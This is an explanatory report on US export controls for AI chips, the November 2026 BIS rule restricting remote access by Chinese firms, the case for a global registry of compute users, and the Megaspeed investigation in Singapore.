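# Global registries of compute users and their role in export control enforcement

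## How chip export controls work and what a registry of users would add

Export controls are laws that forbid companies from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people without a government's permission. In October 2022, the United States extended them to the specialized chips that train and run large AI models, chiefly to keep the most powerful chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. BIS's rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the definition of a controlled chip, and BIS has changed the controls repeatedly since.

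Officials enforcing these rules need to know who owns a chip, where it is and, increasingly, who is using it, all of which is hard to find out. The user may not be the owner, because so much processing capacity on AI chips (compute) is for rent. A company can rent compute in a foreign data center over a network without owning or importing any chips. A registry of compute users would be a shared record of who has access to large amounts of compute, how much, where and for how long. No worldwide registry like this exists.

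### From the chip designer to the final user

A server might contain eight H100s, a chip designed by the American company Nvidia. The H100 is from an older generation but still powers some of America's largest AI data centers, according to the think tank IFP. A contract manufacturer in Taiwan fabricates the chip, and a server maker builds it into a machine. Nvidia knows the server maker, its direct customer, but it knows only what the server maker tells it about the next buyer.

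When the server maker sells to a distributor, it has a company name, a delivery address and a source of payment, but none of these identifies who will run the machine, because the distributor buys to resell. BIS treats such an order as a warning sign if the ultimate owner or user is uncertain, particularly for advanced computing equipment, where a supplier would typically know who that is.

Next the distributor sells to the owner of a data center. At this stage a careful seller can check whether the building has enough power, cooling and floor space for the equipment ordered. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a 2026 guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, recommends this check. Freight forwarders and banks also handle parts of the deal. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people who ran a California company, ALX Solutions, with smuggling AI chips to China.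 According to the complaint, the export papers named freight forwarders as the final recipients, while the money came from companies that the papers did not list as recipients. These two facts look incriminating together, but different firms usually hold the records that show them.

The data center's owner may run the server itself or lease it to a compute provider, a company that rents out access to AI chips. The provider is the first party in the chain with a record of use, consisting of account names, billing details, customers' network addresses and their hours of use. It may still know little about what the customer is doing. Someone who wrote to BIS about cloud computing in 2008 said such providers could not see the applications their customers ran, according to the reply from BIS (2009).

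The customer's name can mislead, because some customers are resellers that buy capacity in bulk and sell it in smaller amounts. The provider's logs then show the reseller, and only the reseller knows the final user. That user may be a subsidiary whose ultimate parent company is in another country. The last two or three companies in the supply chain therefore have the best information about use, while export law has traditionally placed its duties on the first few.

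### The parts of an export control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set the rules for chip exports. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, a company's obligations depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

The first two work like a lookup table. Each controlled item has an entry on the Commerce Control List that gives the reasons for control. The exporter finds the matching column on a chart of countries. An "X" in that column for the destination means that the exporter needs a license, which is BIS's permission for the transaction, unless a listed exception applies. Some entries list the destinations directly instead of using the chart.

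Export controls also restrict end users and end uses. BIS publishes the Entity List, which names organizations that exporters may not supply without a license. Other rules prohibit particular uses, such as weapons programs, and can apply even to goods too ordinary to be on the control list.

These rules also apply abroad. They cover the resale of American items from one foreign country to another and some foreign-made items produced with American technology. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need US government approval even if it never enters the United States.

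Whether an AI chip export needs a license depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates a requirement that dates from November 2023. An exporter needs a license to supply AI chips to any company, wherever it is located, if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations, which includes China). A seller shipping to a firm in Singapore therefore has to find out who owns the firm.

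Many of the prohibitions apply only to a company that acts with "knowledge", which BIS's regulations define more broadly than everyday usage does. The definition includes "awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. Officials and courts can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS has begun to apply this definition in full. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement based on what an exporter had reason to know, and not just on what it actually knew, and calls this an escalation.

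BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance applies the test through a list of "red flags", such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers, or a customer who turns down routine installation or offers cash for an expensive machine that buyers normally finance. An exporter that encounters a red flag must look into it and, if doubts remain, must either drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS. Without a red flag, the exporter has no general duty to "go behind" what the customer says. But it may not deliberately avoid learning more, for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage talk about where the goods will end up. Under the guidance, such a policy is an aggravating factor.

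### Who does the checking

The exporter does almost all of this work, and BIS calls industry the "front line of defense" in its guidance. The exporter classifies its own product, and it still needs any required license if it gets the classification wrong. It also checks the buyer against the lists and judges whether anything looks suspicious.

The government sees much less. BIS examines a sale in advance if the exporter concludes that it needs a license and applies for one. For many other shipments out of the United States, the exporter certifies its own conclusion by entering the code NLR, "no license required", in an electronic customs filing. Evidence of a mistake or a lie tends to emerge later. Morrison Foerster says cases usually begin with cargo detentions at ports, whistleblowers, or end-use checks, in which officials visit a site to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter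 declared it would be. ALX Solutions failed one of these checks in Singapore.

Exporters and Commerce Department officials "currently have no reliable means" of understanding who possesses AI chips after export or how they are being used, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security. The paper adds that anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose and blacklist it. Physical inspections also have limits. In one reported case cited in the paper, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

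CNAS was arguing for security features built into chips, so it had a reason to stress how weak paper checks are. But the prosecutions also suggest that these checks are weak. ALX Solutions was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips in question, so no blacklist could have contained its name.

### Why renting was not exporting

All of the controls above apply to transfers, in which someone ships an item or transmits software or technology. Renting out a computer involves no such transfer, so for more than 15 years BIS treated it as outside those controls.

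BIS first wrote in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the rules apply, that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, since the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. If the user exports the results of a computation, the provider is not the exporter, because the user receives the main benefit. The provider also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

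As an exception, an American company still needed a license if it knew its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. But this exception depended on the same knowledge test, and the letter to BIS had described these businesses as unable to see what their customers were running.

Another, less-noticed part of the 2009 opinion bears directly on a registry. A license exception then let companies send certain computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, in person or remotely. The person who requested the opinion pointed out that cloud software moves work among many machines, so nobody could tell which user was on which computer. BIS agreed and ruled that the condition did not apply in those circumstances.

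BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) confirmed the earlier approach and extended it to software. A foreign customer who runs a program on an American server without downloading it receives no export of that program. The opinion is narrower than later summaries sometimes suggest, since it dealt with access to applications and left open the possibility that technology might be transferred. Nixon Peabody had already observed in *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) that BIS's early opinions on the cloud put the burden of compliance on the user and not the provider.

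A seller needed a license to ship H100 AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but a nearby data center could generally buy the same chips and rent them to that subsidiary. The law firm Wiley confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to places where shipping the hardware would have required a license. BIS then narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

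### How the rules measure compute

Any limit on compute or registry of it needs a unit of measurement. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation (how many binary digits are used for each number).

Reference notes by Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, give the H100 a peak of 1,978.9 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The calculation is then

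1,978.9 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, 989.4 trillion operations per second, and 989.4 × 16 gives the same result. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion for 8-bit work, twice the figure used here, but that assumes the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, a shortcut called sparsity that TPP excludes.

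The H100's score of 15,800 is almost ten times the threshold at which controls begin, according to IFP. License applicants must add up the TPP of all the chips in a shipment and report the total, according to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026. The total for the eight-chip server is about 127,000.

However, TPP measures a server's capacity, not how long a customer uses it. The server scores 127,000 whether a customer rents it for an afternoon or three years, and the difference matters a great deal when training a large model. A record of users would therefore need dates or hours as well as TPP.

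### Records of chips, companies and users

People discussing a "compute registry" often conflate three different things. A chip register lists individual chips or servers with their owners and locations. A company register identifies legal entities and, if it is a good one, shows who owns them. A registry of compute users would link the two and add a record, missing from both, of which company has access to which capacity and for how long.

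Suppose the eight-chip server is in a Malaysian data center, and a local provider rents it to a reseller, which rents it to the subsidiary of a Chinese firm. A chip register would correctly place the server in Malaysia and show nothing wrong. A company register would list the subsidiary's Chinese parent, but nobody outside the reseller would know to look the subsidiary up. Only a record of use would connect the server to the parent. A chip register would be the better tool against smuggling, because if the server were smuggled out of Malaysia and no provider reported it, a registry of users would have no entry for it.

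Individual compute providers hold parts of the third record in their account and billing systems, but nobody has combined these parts into a worldwide record. A 2024 US proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers.

Export control enforcement falls on private firms that lack the means to do it, but probably not because there is no registry. BIS's 1996 know-your-customer guidance deliberately made industry the first line of enforcement, long before AI chips were a concern.

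It is harder to judge whether firms lack the facts they need to vet customers. BIS presented a January 2025 rule as a response to firms' common request for more detailed guidance on due diligence, but a request for guidance is weak evidence that firms couldn't get the facts. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with buying AI chips for China through Janford Realtor, a Florida front company with no legitimate role in the chip industry. A seller could have spotted the mismatch between that buyer and its order without an international database. But a compute provider that sells to a reseller may not be able to identify the final user from its own records.

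A registry would give the provider the fact it is missing. For a seller that preferred not to ask, the registry would work mainly through the knowledge test. The law already infers knowledge when a firm deliberately avoids learning facts, and choosing not to look up a customer begins to resemble that once a registry makes the lookup possible.

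## The November 2026 United States rule on renting out AI chips

US law still generally does not treat renting out AI chips as an export. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the practice by controlling the chips themselves. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a license to ship AI chips to a foreign data center, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows that the data center will supply large amounts of compute to companies from countries of concern (Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China).

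The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news digest, is less precise and describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. The difference matters a great deal in practice, because a restriction that depends on exporting chips does not cover chips that never leave the United States.

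The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the text as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS will decide license applications under the rule, but other officials drafted it. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

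### What triggers the license requirement

The new control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It applies when the company shipping or transferring the chips has "knowledge" that a data center will provide "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen. The access must be to or for a company that is headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS will decide applications case by case.

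BIS has applied the ultimate parent test to buyers of AI chips since November 2023. The seller now has to apply the same test to the buyer's customers.

The word "indirect" extends the question to users who have no contract with the provider. When a local provider rents the server in Malaysia to a reseller, which rents it to a Chinese firm's subsidiary, the subsidiary has indirect access to the provider's data center, even though the provider may never have heard of it. The phrase "to or for" probably also covers a contractor that runs jobs on a Chinese company's behalf, although BIS may have to confirm that.

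US export rules usually don't cover foreign-made items with a small enough share of American content, an allowance known as *de minimis*. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a foreign company that builds the chips into its own product may not rely on this allowance under the rule if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

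### How many chips make 12 million TPP

A volume of compute is "significant" when it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or 95 of the eight-chip servers described earlier.

Newer chips reach it much sooner. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a single rack holding 72 chips of the B300 generation. Nvidia rates each chip at about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, leaving out the sparsity shortcut. This gives

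15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP per chip, and
72 × 60,000 = 4,320,000 TPP per rack.

Two racks stay under the threshold and the third crosses it. In chips, the limit is 200.

That is a small installation by industry standards. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), Noah Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a report that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. INF Tech would be several times over the threshold, but Tan judges that 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model and orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

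Six months before the rule came out, Tan suggested that BIS scrutinize license applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. The government set a far lower threshold. One reason may be that the rule's stated purpose covers running advanced models as well as training them, and running a model takes fewer chips. A low threshold also makes it harder for a customer to avoid scrutiny by splitting its orders, but it requires many more operators to investigate their customers.

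It isn't obvious whether an operator should count each customer's compute separately or add it together. BIS refers in the preamble to access for "an entity" in one sentence and to compute for "companies" in others. Suppose a data center rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms. Each firm is well below the threshold, but together they use 800 chips and exceed it. If the total counts, an operator can't ignore its small customers. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

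The count also covers "linked data centers", which are facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator can't put 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Japan, run them as one system for a Chinese customer, and treat each site as below the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider using separate compute for customers from countries of concern.

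The rule does not add together rentals from unconnected providers. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of three such providers and end up with 2,100, nearly three times the threshold. None of the three would need a license, and each could answer every question about its own sales truthfully. Tan had warned that customers could spread training across several clusters to hide their total use. A registry of compute users would reveal the total by combining the three providers' records. But the rule allows these rentals, so it would also have to change before anyone could act on that information.

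### Data centers that already have the chips

The rule also covers changes of use after the sale. If a data center abroad begins supplying compute above the threshold to companies from countries of concern, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a license at that point, even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original export. Otherwise, an operator could easily avoid the control by buying chips for local customers, waiting a few months and then renting them to a Chinese company.

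The legal basis is the definition of "transfer (in-country)" in US export rules, which includes a change in an item's end use within the same foreign country. BIS can therefore treat a new use of the chips as a transaction that needs its permission, even though the chips don't move. This means operators have to keep checking customers after they sign. A Thai customer could be taken over by a Chinese company within two years of signing, and that alone could create a license requirement.

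Data centers that were already serving such customers before November 19 have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue, a deadline AIAIAI.FYI gives as February 17, 2027. Operators must have the license by then, so meeting the deadline depends on how fast BIS processes applications as well as on their own paperwork. Tan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that enforcing the hardware controls already strains BIS.

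Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". The threat of losing the next shipment of chips should work well against a company that is still expanding, but it is weaker against one that has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also reports that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access, so some operators may dispute those assertions as well as the deadline.

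Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions. According to AIAIAI.FYI, they have until December 21, 2026, to finish.

### An exemption by workload and five extra countries

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security.

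The exemption will matter to Chinese companies that run large social media or shopping services. An operator that relies on it must also establish what its customer is using the chips for, both before and after the contract begins. This is difficult because the same chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next.

The second main part of the rule requires much less investigation by exporters. They now need a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. As with the older country chart, the requirement depends on the destination and applies whether or not the exporter has reason to suspect the customer. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

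A buyer in these five countries is exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the transactions. Stan describes the reports as monthly. They should give BIS a regular record of chips going to American-owned data centers in the region, which is part of what a chip register would hold. BIS could not learn from delivery records alone who rents the chips afterwards.

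In the rule, BIS also warns other governments that if a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, add license requirements or downgrade its export control status. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing that the United States never enforced.

### What an operator has to find out

The new rule requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in countries of concern. BIS's older guidance required exporters to investigate only if they saw a red flag.

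This duty is wider than the license test. For example, a Chinese investor could hold 10% of a company that is based in Singapore and has no parent company. Under the headquarters test, the operator would not need to treat the company as Chinese, but it would still have to find out about the investor and decide whether the stake amounts to control.

The table lists the facts an operator of a foreign data center needs to determine whether it must apply for a license.

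| Fact | Where the operator can find it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rule covers the chips, and their TPP | Own data and the manufacturer's specifications | Little |
| Capacity supplied to each customer | Own data | The method of adding up customers is unclear |
| Whether its sites count as linked | Own data | The definition leaves room for argument |
| When service to a customer began | Own data | Little |
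| The direct customer's legal identity | Own data, checked against public records | A shell company can have genuine papers |
| The customer's headquarters | Public records, in most cases | The registered address may not be where managers work |
| The ultimate parent and its headquarters | Public records in some countries, otherwise only the customer's word | Chains of companies across several countries |
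| Other ownership or control from countries of concern | Public records in part, often not at all | Private shareholders and informal control |
| Users behind a reseller | Not at all, unless the reseller discloses them | The reseller may want to protect its customer list |
| Kind of workload | Own data in principle | Providers generally say they do not look |

The operator can answer questions about quantity from its own systems. Questions about identity are harder, and each company between the operator and the user adds to the difficulty. Technical records don't help much. Tan points out that shell companies can hide who owns a customer and virtual private networks can mask where its users are.

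Foreign law may sometimes prevent an operator from asking for ownership data. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) warned that European data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the data that BIS wants under a separate rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. An operator under the new rule could face the same conflict, although it needs to trace a parent company rather than add up the stakes of everyone on a blacklist.

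Tan writes that cloud providers are technically able to monitor what customers run but generally say they don't, partly for privacy. If a registry listed only names and capacities, the recommender exemption would still depend on the customer's word. To change that, the registry would also have to record the declared purpose of the compute, and someone would have to check the declarations.

"The operator" can also be more than one company. Some data centers lease space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers, an arrangement called colocation. The building's owner can measure how much electricity a tenant uses, but the tenant has the customer accounts.

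A server maker is in a worse position than any of these companies. Nearly all the facts in the table are in its buyer's records, and many don't exist yet at the time of sale. It has to judge what a data center will do with the chips, even though the data center may not have signed up its customers yet.

### How sellers and lenders reacted

Sellers reportedly responded within days by setting a stricter limit than the government's. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, about companies that sell Nvidia chips. These companies had told "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI compute, that they would not supply them if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. The rule allows a neocloud to rent Chinese companies several hundred H100s without a license, and more for recommender systems.

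Nvidia had already been tightening its own terms. Ten days before the rule took effect, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the company's cloud partners had to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. The sellers' new condition in effect raised that minimum to 100%.

The supply of servers slowed too. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, collects several reports:

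- Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.
- Dell and Supermicro, two large server makers, told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order.
- Banks put loans for related projects on hold.
- Data center operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips.

SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The figure comes from one firm and combines delayed and cancelled deals, so it is better evidence that business stopped suddenly than that it was permanently lost.

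Stan reports that thousands of B300 chips have gone up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese firms, and that B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. Asian data centers are trying to attract American customers to fill the space.

This resale trade could make enforcement harder. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company called GPU Mart attributed a surge in B300 sales to the rule. It also mentions a vendor in Shenzhen who claims to sell to Russians and Iranians as well. Officials know where a chip is when it sits in an Indonesian data center with a known Chinese tenant, but they may lose track of both the chip and its user if the operator sells it to a dealer.

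### Can firms enforce the rule without a registry?

The sellers' response could suggest that limits on renting out chips can be enforced without an international registry. In about a week, and without any new database, private companies made access to Nvidia's chips conditional on having no Chinese customers. They could do this because neoclouds need chips to grow. If the aim is to stop well-known Chinese technology companies such as ByteDance and Tencent from renting abroad, sellers can recognize them without a registry.

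The opposite reading is that sellers turned away a whole group because they couldn't tell permitted customers from prohibited ones. The strictness of their condition supports this. A seller in California can't see how many chips a data center in Johor assigns to each tenant, or whether a tenant is ranking videos or training a model. A ban on Chinese customers is also easier to write into a contract than a limit of 12,000,000 TPP that excludes recommender systems.

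But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because sellers knew roughly as much about their customers' customers on November 26 as they had on November 9, when Nvidia's limit was still about half. The difference was that a seller that misjudged a data center's customers now risked breaking the law, while turning away a neocloud meant losing one sale in a market with other buyers. Nvidia was also under intense political scrutiny over smuggling that month, which gave everyone in its supply chain another reason to be cautious. Some sellers might have refused all Chinese business even with perfect information.

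The halted shipments are weaker evidence for either side. AI chips going to Malaysia or Thailand now need a license even if no Chinese customer is involved, except for reported sales to American-owned buyers. A server maker that stops shipping there may therefore be waiting for permission. The $12.58 billion probably includes a lot of business of this kind.

Even under a ban on all Chinese customers, the neocloud still has to identify them. It has to promise that none of its capacity will go to Chinese firms, and to keep that promise it must know who its customers' ultimate parents are and who is behind its resellers. These are the facts in the table that are hardest for it to find. It can stop dealing with resellers and with anyone whose ownership is unclear, which would shut out some legitimate customers, or it can sign the promise without knowing whether it can keep it.

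Private firms can therefore enforce a crude version of the rule against well-known companies, but they are much less able to enforce the rule as written, which has a capacity threshold and covers indirect users. A registry would help most with subsidiaries and resellers. It is uncertain whether sellers would then relax their ban, because they would have the information but still be liable.

### Data centers on US soil

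The rule does not cover compute that Chinese companies rent from data centers in the United States. Its preamble refers to data centers "wherever located", but the license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip sale from an American seller to an American data center is none of these. Tan explains that this is true even if the buyer is the US subsidiary of a foreign company.

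Chinese companies can also build their own data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

*U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centers in the United States rather than abroad. The group attributes most of that to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and estimates that ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers by the end of 2026.

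The range around that estimate runs from 10,000 to 200,000, which reflects how little outsiders can see. Even the lowest figure is dozens of times the amount that would require a license in Malaysia. However, Rogelberg notes that some of the rentals may have nothing to do with Chinese AI labs. ByteDance, for instance, still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business.

One argument for leaving the route open is that US intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese company that trains its models in Virginia may expose more to them than one that trains in Johor. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies have preferred data centers in third countries. But Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to turn to American ones, and the November rule created that incentive.

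Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He called remote access a feature of the previous policy, not a loophole. That is a fair description of the law before November 19.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress would have to act to bring American data centers under the same controls. The Remote Access Security Act would change the legal definition of an export to include remote access to compute. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, wherever the chips are, and impose civil and criminal penalties on providers in the United States as well as abroad.

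The House of Representatives passed a first version of the bill in 2024 as part of a larger package on China, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version. On November 12, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, predicted that this bill or something similar would advance because Huang, whom they saw as the biggest defender of chip sales to China, had just resigned. Huang returned to the job before the end of the month. Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill as pending on December 4.

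The bill would give BIS a power it could use, delay using or hold as a bargaining tool with China, so passing it would not immediately restrict anything. Industry groups and some foreign governments object to the breadth of that power. If BIS did issue regulations under it, cloud providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. That would extend the checks in the table to every large American cloud company, again without giving the companies a shared source for this information.

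In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer presented it as giving American companies the legal clarity to report. The department would receive the names only of customers that a provider already suspected and chose to report, so it would not learn about a subsidiary that had passed for an ordinary Singaporean business.

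## Megaspeed and the data centers that served Chinese firms

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in Southeast Asia, especially in Malaysia. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation of this business. ByteDance is the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware at one Malaysian provider, Aolani Cloud, and reportedly accounts for nearly 70% of the data center operator DayOne's business. Alibaba plans to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang.

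The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, because Reuters obtained its internal records. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth a combined US$13.3 billion (the title's figure is in Singapore dollars). US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed over possible smuggling, so the case involves both rentals that were probably legal and alleged crimes.

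### The company and its owners

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes Megaspeed as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from zero to $294 million.

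On paper, Megaspeed belongs to Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023. Both companies' filings list only two officers, a director, Tan Yong Peng, and a company secretary. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, tried to find Tan but could not locate him. The address of his investment company was a co-working space, where a receptionist had no record of the company.

*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) describes Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, as Megaspeed's chief executive and chairperson at the time of the investigation, and as one of its "key controllers". She is not among the listed officers, so a registry that copied its ownership data from company filings would have missed her.

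### Orders, deposits and leases

The largest customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Most of the servers came from Aivres Systems, a California manufacturer with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the biggest entries, including these:

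| Counterparty | Role | Entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apex | Customer | Refundable deposit for 615 computing modules, March 2025 | $2.12 billion |
| Apex | Customer | Refundable deposit for 440 Blackwell systems, March 2025 | $1.52 billion |
| Apex | Customer | Additional 44,820 petaflops, due by February 28, 2026 | $1.1 billion |
| Apex | Customer | Agreement involving 2,248 computing modules | $445 million |
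| Aivres | Server maker | 249 GB300 modules, July 2025 | $804 million |
| Aivres | Server maker | 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million |
| Aivres | Server maker | 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million |
| YTL DC South | Landlord | 96 megawatts for seven years, May 2025 | $897 million |
| Computility Technology | Landlord | Proposed 100-megawatt facility, August 2025 | $781 million |

These sums overlap, so they do not add up to Megaspeed's sales. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether Megaspeed had any US export licenses it needed.

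Some purchases do seem to match particular rentals. Megaspeed ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and one of its agreements with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules. The July 2025 order also fits the additional capacity promised to Apex. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and

44,820 petaflops ÷ 249 modules = 180 petaflops per module,

which is the speed of a 72-chip GB300 rack on 16-bit numbers. The modules are therefore probably whole racks, and Megaspeed probably ordered them to serve Apex. At 4,320,000 TPP each, 249 racks come to about 1.08 billion TPP, roughly 90 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

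The deposits are surprisingly large. Apex deposited about $3.45 million per system in both March 2025 entries, while Aivres charged Megaspeed about $3.2 million for each GB300 module, before additional components. If the systems were similar, Apex was advancing roughly the price of the hardware. That looks more like financing a purchase than securing a rental, although the deposits may also have covered other costs.

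### Findings, allegations and replies

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes these dates from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal side of the investigation. Bot Mutiny found no report of charges against Megaspeed as of November 24.

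Singapore's police and customs service started their own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations in server purchases. A year later the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense relating to those declarations. But they assessed that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and they warned her and barred her from returning. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

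On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not state that any of them had diverted a chip.

The most serious allegation is that Megaspeed supplied chips to China itself. According to Parekh, the Wall Street Journal saw records of Megaspeed arranging to send nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips to companies in China, but the records do not show what arrived. The documents Reuters reviewed do not show hardware reaching China either. Culper Research, a firm that had bet against Nvidia's stock, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips.

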